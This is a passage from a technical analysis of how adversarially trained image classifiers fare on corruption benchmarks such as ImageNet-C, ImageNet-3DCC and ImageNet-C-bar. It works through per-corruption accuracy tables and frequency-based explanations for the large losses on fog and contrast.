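The three networks of size L give the fairest comparison. On clean images, FARE loses 12.8 points of caption quality relative to CLIP, while AdvXLCLIP-L loses only 4.2 and is far more robust. ViT-B scores much lower, but most of its low score can't be attributed to adversarial training, because it is a smaller network that was never trained on captions.

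AdvXL's second stage, which trains on ImageNet, seems to undo some of the benefit. On COCO, one of the two caption datasets, the H-sized network scores 122.7 without this stage and 106.3 with it, compared with 121.3 for standard CLIP. The drop resembles the forgetting that Liu and colleagues saw when they started from ImageNet-21K. The perturbations might have little to do with it, though, because training on 1,000 fixed categories could make a network lose details needed for captions, such as written text, even if every image were clean.

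With web-scale adversarial pre-training, a robust network is nearly as accurate as a standard one on clean images. These results are the best reason to think more data could narrow the corruption gap. If the relation between clean and corruption accuracy holds for such networks, most of the gap could disappear.

However, caption quality is only indirect evidence. Malik and colleagues tested 500 images per dataset, and the language model may compensate for some weaknesses of the image network. The original CLIP is not the strongest standard network of its size. A more direct test would compare AdvXLCLIP-L on ImageNet-C with a standard ViT-L trained on the same images and captions. To match the standard L-size CLIP models in the data-scaling study, AdvXLCLIP-L would have to keep roughly 71% to 85% of its clean accuracy under corruption.

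## Whether the gap depends on the type of corruption and the test suite

The gap depends heavily on the type of corruption. In the two adversarially trained ResNets with published results for every ImageNet-C corruption, fog and contrast account for about half of the average gap. On pixelated images, both networks are more accurate than their standard counterparts. Few published results cover newer architectures or other test suites, so it is less clear whether the same pattern appears there.

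### Accuracy on each corruption

Liu and colleagues plot accuracy on ImageNet-C by severity but not by corruption. Rusak and colleagues give the most detailed figures, listing accuracy on each corruption, averaged over the five severities, for the ResNet-50 from Shafahi's group and the ResNet-152 from Xie's.

| Group | Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | Difference | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, robust | Difference |
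|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 29.3% | 20.5% | −8.8 | 35.7% | 35.2% | −0.5 |
| Noise | Shot | 27.0% | 19.1% | −7.9 | 34.3% | 34.4% | +0.1 |
| Noise | Impulse | 23.8% | 12.4% | −11.4 | 29.6% | 24.8% | −4.8 |
| Blur | Defocus | 38.7% | 21.4% | −17.3 | 45.1% | 22.1% | −23.0 |
| Blur | Glass | 26.8% | 30.8% | +4.0 | 32.8% | 31.7% | −1.1 |
| Blur | Motion | 38.7% | 30.4% | −8.3 | 48.4% | 30.9% | −17.5 |
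| Blur | Zoom | 36.2% | 31.4% | −4.8 | 40.5% | 32.0% | −8.5 |
| Weather | Snow | 32.5% | 24.4% | −8.1 | 38.7% | 42.0% | +3.3 |
| Weather | Frost | 38.1% | 25.6% | −12.5 | 43.9% | 40.4% | −3.5 |
| Weather | Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | −40.0 | 49.1% | 4.6% | −44.5 |
| Weather | Brightness | 68.0% | 51.1% | −16.9 | 71.2% | 58.8% | −12.4 |
| Digital | Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | −31.3 | 42.8% | 9.3% | −33.5 |
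| Digital | Elastic | 45.2% | 45.4% | +0.2 | 51.1% | 47.2% | −3.9 |
| Digital | Pixelate | 44.8% | 53.4% | +8.6 | 50.5% | 54.1% | +3.6 |
| Digital | JPEG | 53.4% | 56.3% | +2.9 | 60.5% | 58.0% | −2.5 |

The robust ResNet-50 is more accurate than the standard one on pixelated images, glass blur and JPEG compression, and the robust ResNet-152 is more accurate than its standard version on pixelated images and snow. The differences of 0.2 points on elastic distortion and 0.1 on shot noise are too small to count as improvements. Universal adversarial training also helped AlexNet most on pixelated images, raising its accuracy on them from 28.2% to 42.3%.

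These wins understate how well the robust networks withstand the corruptions, because those networks start 13 to 15 points behind on clean images. Pixelation lowers the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about 30 points and the robust one's by only about 7. Brightness, by contrast, is the mildest corruption in the suite, so the robust networks' gaps of 16.9 and 12.4 points there mostly reflect their lower clean accuracy.

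Averages for the four groups can be misleading, because fog dominates the weather group and contrast dominates the digital group. The weather gap is 19.4 points for ResNet-50 and 14.3 for ResNet-152, but without fog it drops to 12.5 and 4.2. In the digital group, the robust ResNet-50 is 4.9 points behind on average, but 3.9 points ahead when contrast is excluded. Within the blur group, both robust networks lose far more accuracy on defocus blur than on glass blur, which also displaces pixels locally.

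### Fog and contrast

Fog is the third-easiest corruption for the standard ResNet-50 and the hardest for the robust one, which classifies only 5.8% of foggy images correctly. Contrast is nearly as hard for it, at 7.8%. Without these two corruptions, the average gap shrinks from 10.1 points to 6.2 for ResNet-50 and from 9.9 to 5.4 for ResNet-152. Other architectures show the same weakness. Universal adversarial training lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 18.1% to 4.3% on fog and from 14.7% to 4.8% on contrast, and the CrossViT that Berrios and Deza trained on rotated and perturbed images lost the most accuracy on the same two corruptions. Ford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), found that adversarial training also significantly lowers accuracy on severe fog and contrast on CIFAR-10, whose images are small. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images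 with the strongest fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for a standard network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three robust ones.

The fog results suggest another reason, besides a greater reliance on shape, why the accuracy of robust networks levels off at high severities in ARES-Bench. The robust ResNet-50 averages 5.8% over the five severities of fog, so it gets at most 29% of images right even in the lightest fog. A network that does this badly at low severity has little accuracy left to lose at higher ones. Corruptions like this may therefore account for some of the levelling off, but measuring how much would require results by both corruption and severity.

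### The frequency account

Croce and colleagues cite a frequency-based explanation for the drop in accuracy on fog. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and large shapes, while high frequencies carry texture, sharp edges and most of the visible grain in noise. If adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies, the network should do relatively well when a corruption damages fine detail and badly when the corruption changes the broad pattern of light.

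Fog mainly changes a photograph's low frequencies, which make up its broad pattern of light and dark. Lowering the contrast also changes mostly the low frequencies, because it weakens every frequency in the same proportion and most of a photograph's energy is in the low ones.

The filtering test by Liu and colleagues supports the first part of this account, that robust networks rely more on low frequencies. In every architecture they tested, adversarial training lowered the average cutoff frequency that a network needs to classify an image correctly. The cutoff fell from 32.1 to 22.8 in ResNet-50 and by less, from 26.7 to 21.9, in ConvNeXt-L.

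The size of this drop does not predict the average corruption gap. The cutoff falls more for Swin-S (8.9) than for ConvNeXt-L (4.8), but ConvNeXt-L has the larger gap in corruption score, at 14.7 points compared with 8.0. This is consistent with the account, which predicts gains on some corruptions and losses on others, but it makes the cutoff a poor guide to a network's overall accuracy on corrupted images.

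A more direct test is to remove high frequencies from the images and see whether a standard network then behaves like a robust one. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports CIFAR-10 results for networks whose input images first pass through a low-pass filter, which keeps only the low frequencies, or a high-pass filter, which keeps only the high ones.

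| CIFAR-10 corruption | Standard | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 47.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 89.3% | 64.5% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.6% | 90.6% | 74.9% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 72.1% |

The low-pass filter lowers accuracy on fog and contrast and raises it on every kind of blur, as the account predicts. Adversarial training has a similar effect on fog, contrast, glass blur and Gaussian blur, but it doesn't help with defocus or motion blur. So even on CIFAR-10, adversarial training does more than make the network ignore high frequencies.

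### What the account gets wrong on ImageNet

The frequency account correctly predicts the losses on fog and contrast and the gains on pixelated images, which have lost their fine detail. It also fits the ResNet-50's gains on JPEG compression and glass blur.

This explanation fails on defocus blur. Defocus blur removes fine detail and leaves large shapes in place, so robust networks should do well on it, but it causes their largest losses after fog and contrast. Lower clean accuracy can't explain this, because the robust ResNet-50 keeps about 35% of its clean accuracy under defocus blur, while the standard one keeps about half.

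The robust ResNet-152 roughly matches its standard counterpart on two of the three noise corruptions (Gaussian, shot and impulse), which is a good result given its lower clean accuracy. The robust ResNet-50 is 8 to 11 points behind its counterpart on all three, even though noise adds a lot of high-frequency detail, which should give robust networks an advantage.

Reliance on shape doesn't explain the fog and contrast losses either. Rusak and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of ordinary and stylised pictures, which encourages a network to use shape instead of texture. Its accuracy was 47% on fog and 43% on contrast, compared with 46% and 39% for the standard network.

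Another possible explanation is that robust networks learn to ignore faint differences in brightness. If two neighbouring areas of a photograph differ by 100 on the 0–255 scale, they differ by only 5 at a twentieth of the original contrast. An attack with a radius of 4/255 can reverse that difference by raising every value in the darker area by 4 and lowering every value in the brighter one by 4. A network trained against such attacks therefore can't safely use a pattern that faint, though a standard network can.

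This would explain the losses on fog, which also reduces contrast, and on defocus blur, which weakens the differences between neighbouring areas. It would also explain why pixelation does so little harm, since large brightness differences between neighbouring blocks remain. The ARES-Bench filter results are compatible with this explanation, since a robust network could use low frequencies simply because they are the strongest part of the image.

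Results from training with noise partly support this explanation. Random noise averages out over a large area, so it shouldn't stop a network from using faint but broad patterns. When Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half of the images, its accuracy stayed at 39% on contrast and fell only from 46% to 44% on fog. On CIFAR-10, however, Yin and colleagues found that a network trained with Gaussian noise got 57.0% on contrast, 20 points less than the adversarially trained network. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, which leaves fewer pixels to average over, but that may not explain such a large loss.

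Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s would allow a better test because they differ only in the perturbations used in training. If robust networks fail on faint patterns, accuracy on fog, contrast and defocus blur should fall steadily as the perturbation radius grows, and faster than accuracy on clean images. The published averages for these models aren't enough to check this, but the models are public, so the test needs no new training.

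### How ImageNet-3DCC uses scene depth

ImageNet-C applies fog and blur to the whole image in the same way, regardless of how far away the objects are. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues made more realistic corruptions by accounting for the scene's geometry. ImageNet has no depth measurements, so for the ImageNet version they used MiDaS, a network that estimates the depth of each pixel from a single photograph.

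The fog follows a standard optical model. For a pixel $x$ with clean colour $R(x)$ and depth $d(x)$, the foggy colour is

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $A$ is the colour of the light scattered by the fog, $\beta$ sets how thick the fog is, and $t$ is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. If $\beta d$ is 0.5 for a dog in the foreground and 2 for the trees behind it, the dog keeps 61% of its contrast and the trees keep 14%.

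For focus blur, the method splits the scene into layers by depth and keeps a near or far region sharp. It blurs each layer according to its distance from that region, then recombines the layers. For motion blur, it converts the photograph into a 3D point cloud and renders views from several positions as a virtual camera moves through the scene. It fills in areas that were hidden in the original and combines the views. Nearby objects therefore blur more than distant ones, as in a real photograph taken from a moving car.

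ImageNet-3DCC has 12 corruptions, each at five severities:

| Type | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Focus | Near focus, far focus |
| Camera motion | Motion blur across the image (XY), motion blur towards or away from the scene (Z) |
| Weather | 3D fog |
| Lighting | Flash |
| Video | H.265 compression at an average bit rate, H.265 compression at a constant rate factor, bit errors |
| Sensor and colour | ISO noise, low light, colour quantisation |

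The last three don't use depth. Low light darkens the image and adds noise, and colour quantisation reduces the number of distinct colours.

Estimated depth seems accurate enough for generating these corruptions. Kar and colleagues corrupted 1,280 images from a dataset with known depth, once using the true depth and once using MiDaS estimates. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was lowest for far focus, at 0.69.

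### Robust networks on ImageNet-3DCC

RobustBench added ImageNet-3DCC to its corruption leaderboard in May 2022, and that leaderboard includes Salman and colleagues' robust WideResNet-50-2. But the model list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software has only one corruption accuracy per network, from ImageNet-C, so it is unclear whether the robust network is also less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on the 3D corruptions.

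The ImageNet comparison by Kar and colleagues doesn't settle this, because none of its eight networks had ordinary adversarial training. The closest is the ResNet-50 that Rusak's group trained on learned worst-case noise. Its mCE on ImageNet-C is slightly lower than the AugMix network's, 63 against 65, but the two perform about equally on ImageNet-3DCC. Its advantage on ImageNet-C may have come from that suite's three noise corruptions, since noise makes up a smaller share of ImageNet-3DCC. The gap between an adversarially trained network and a standard one could change between the suites in the same way.

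Kar and colleagues tested adversarial training on other tasks, estimating depth and surface orientation in photographs of building interiors. The adversarially trained networks had lower average error on the 3D corruptions than an ordinary baseline. This is weak evidence about ImageNet, since estimating a value for every pixel is very different from naming the main object.

The results by corruption suggest, as a rough guess, a gap of about 9 points on ImageNet-3DCC for both ResNets, only slightly smaller than on ImageNet-C. This guess assumes that 3D fog hurts robust networks as much as ordinary fog does, and that the other 11 corruptions hurt them as much as the 13 ImageNet-C corruptions other than fog and contrast do on average.

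The guess could be wrong in either direction. The gap could be wider because low light reduces contrast and four of the 12 corruptions are forms of focus or motion blur. But robust networks may do well on the two kinds of video compression, as the ResNet-50 did on JPEG, and fog may do less harm when the main object is near the camera and keeps most of its contrast.

### ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C

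ImageNet-C-bar contains ten corruptions chosen to look as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C. *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), a survey of corruption robustness, lists them. Six are forms of noise: brown, blue, Perlin, plasma, single-frequency and concentric sine waves. The other four are checkerboard patterns, caustic refraction (the distortion of light by moving water), sparkles and inverse sparkles.

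The suite is a good test of the frequency account because several of its noises have known frequency content. Blue noise is strongest at high frequencies and brown noise at low ones. If the account is right, the accuracy gap between a robust network and its standard counterpart should be smaller on blue noise than on brown.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), the paper that introduced ConvNeXt, reports average errors on ImageNet-C-bar of 57.7% for a standard ResNet-50, 40.0% for a standard ConvNeXt-T and 34.4% for a standard ConvNeXt-B. A robust ConvNeXt-B would need 65.6% accuracy to match the standard one. The robust versions have a clean accuracy of about 76% to 77%, so to match it they could lose only about 11 points to these corruptions, while the standard network loses 18.

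Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C is no longer a good test of how models handle unfamiliar images, because the web-scale datasets used to train many current models already contain blur, JPEG artefacts and similar damage. A high score may only show that a model has seen these corruptions before. Their benchmark, LAION-C, has six new types of distortion designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on such datasets.

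Most robust networks were trained only on ImageNet, so part of their large deficit on ImageNet-C against standard networks trained on web data may come from training on fewer corrupted photographs. The standard networks would lose some of that advantage on LAION-C. The difference in training data would not affect comparisons between networks trained on ImageNet alone, such as the standard and robust ConvNeXts.

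It is unclear whether anyone has tested large adversarially trained ConvNeXts or ViTs on ImageNet-3DCC, ImageNet-C-bar or LAION-C. Nearly all the evidence on how these networks handle corruption comes from averages over ImageNet-C, and it isn't known whether they share the older ResNets' weakness on fog and contrast. If they do, those two corruptions could account for much of ConvNeXt's roughly 10-point gap. Otherwise, the gap must be spread more evenly over the other corruptions and would be more likely to appear on other suites.
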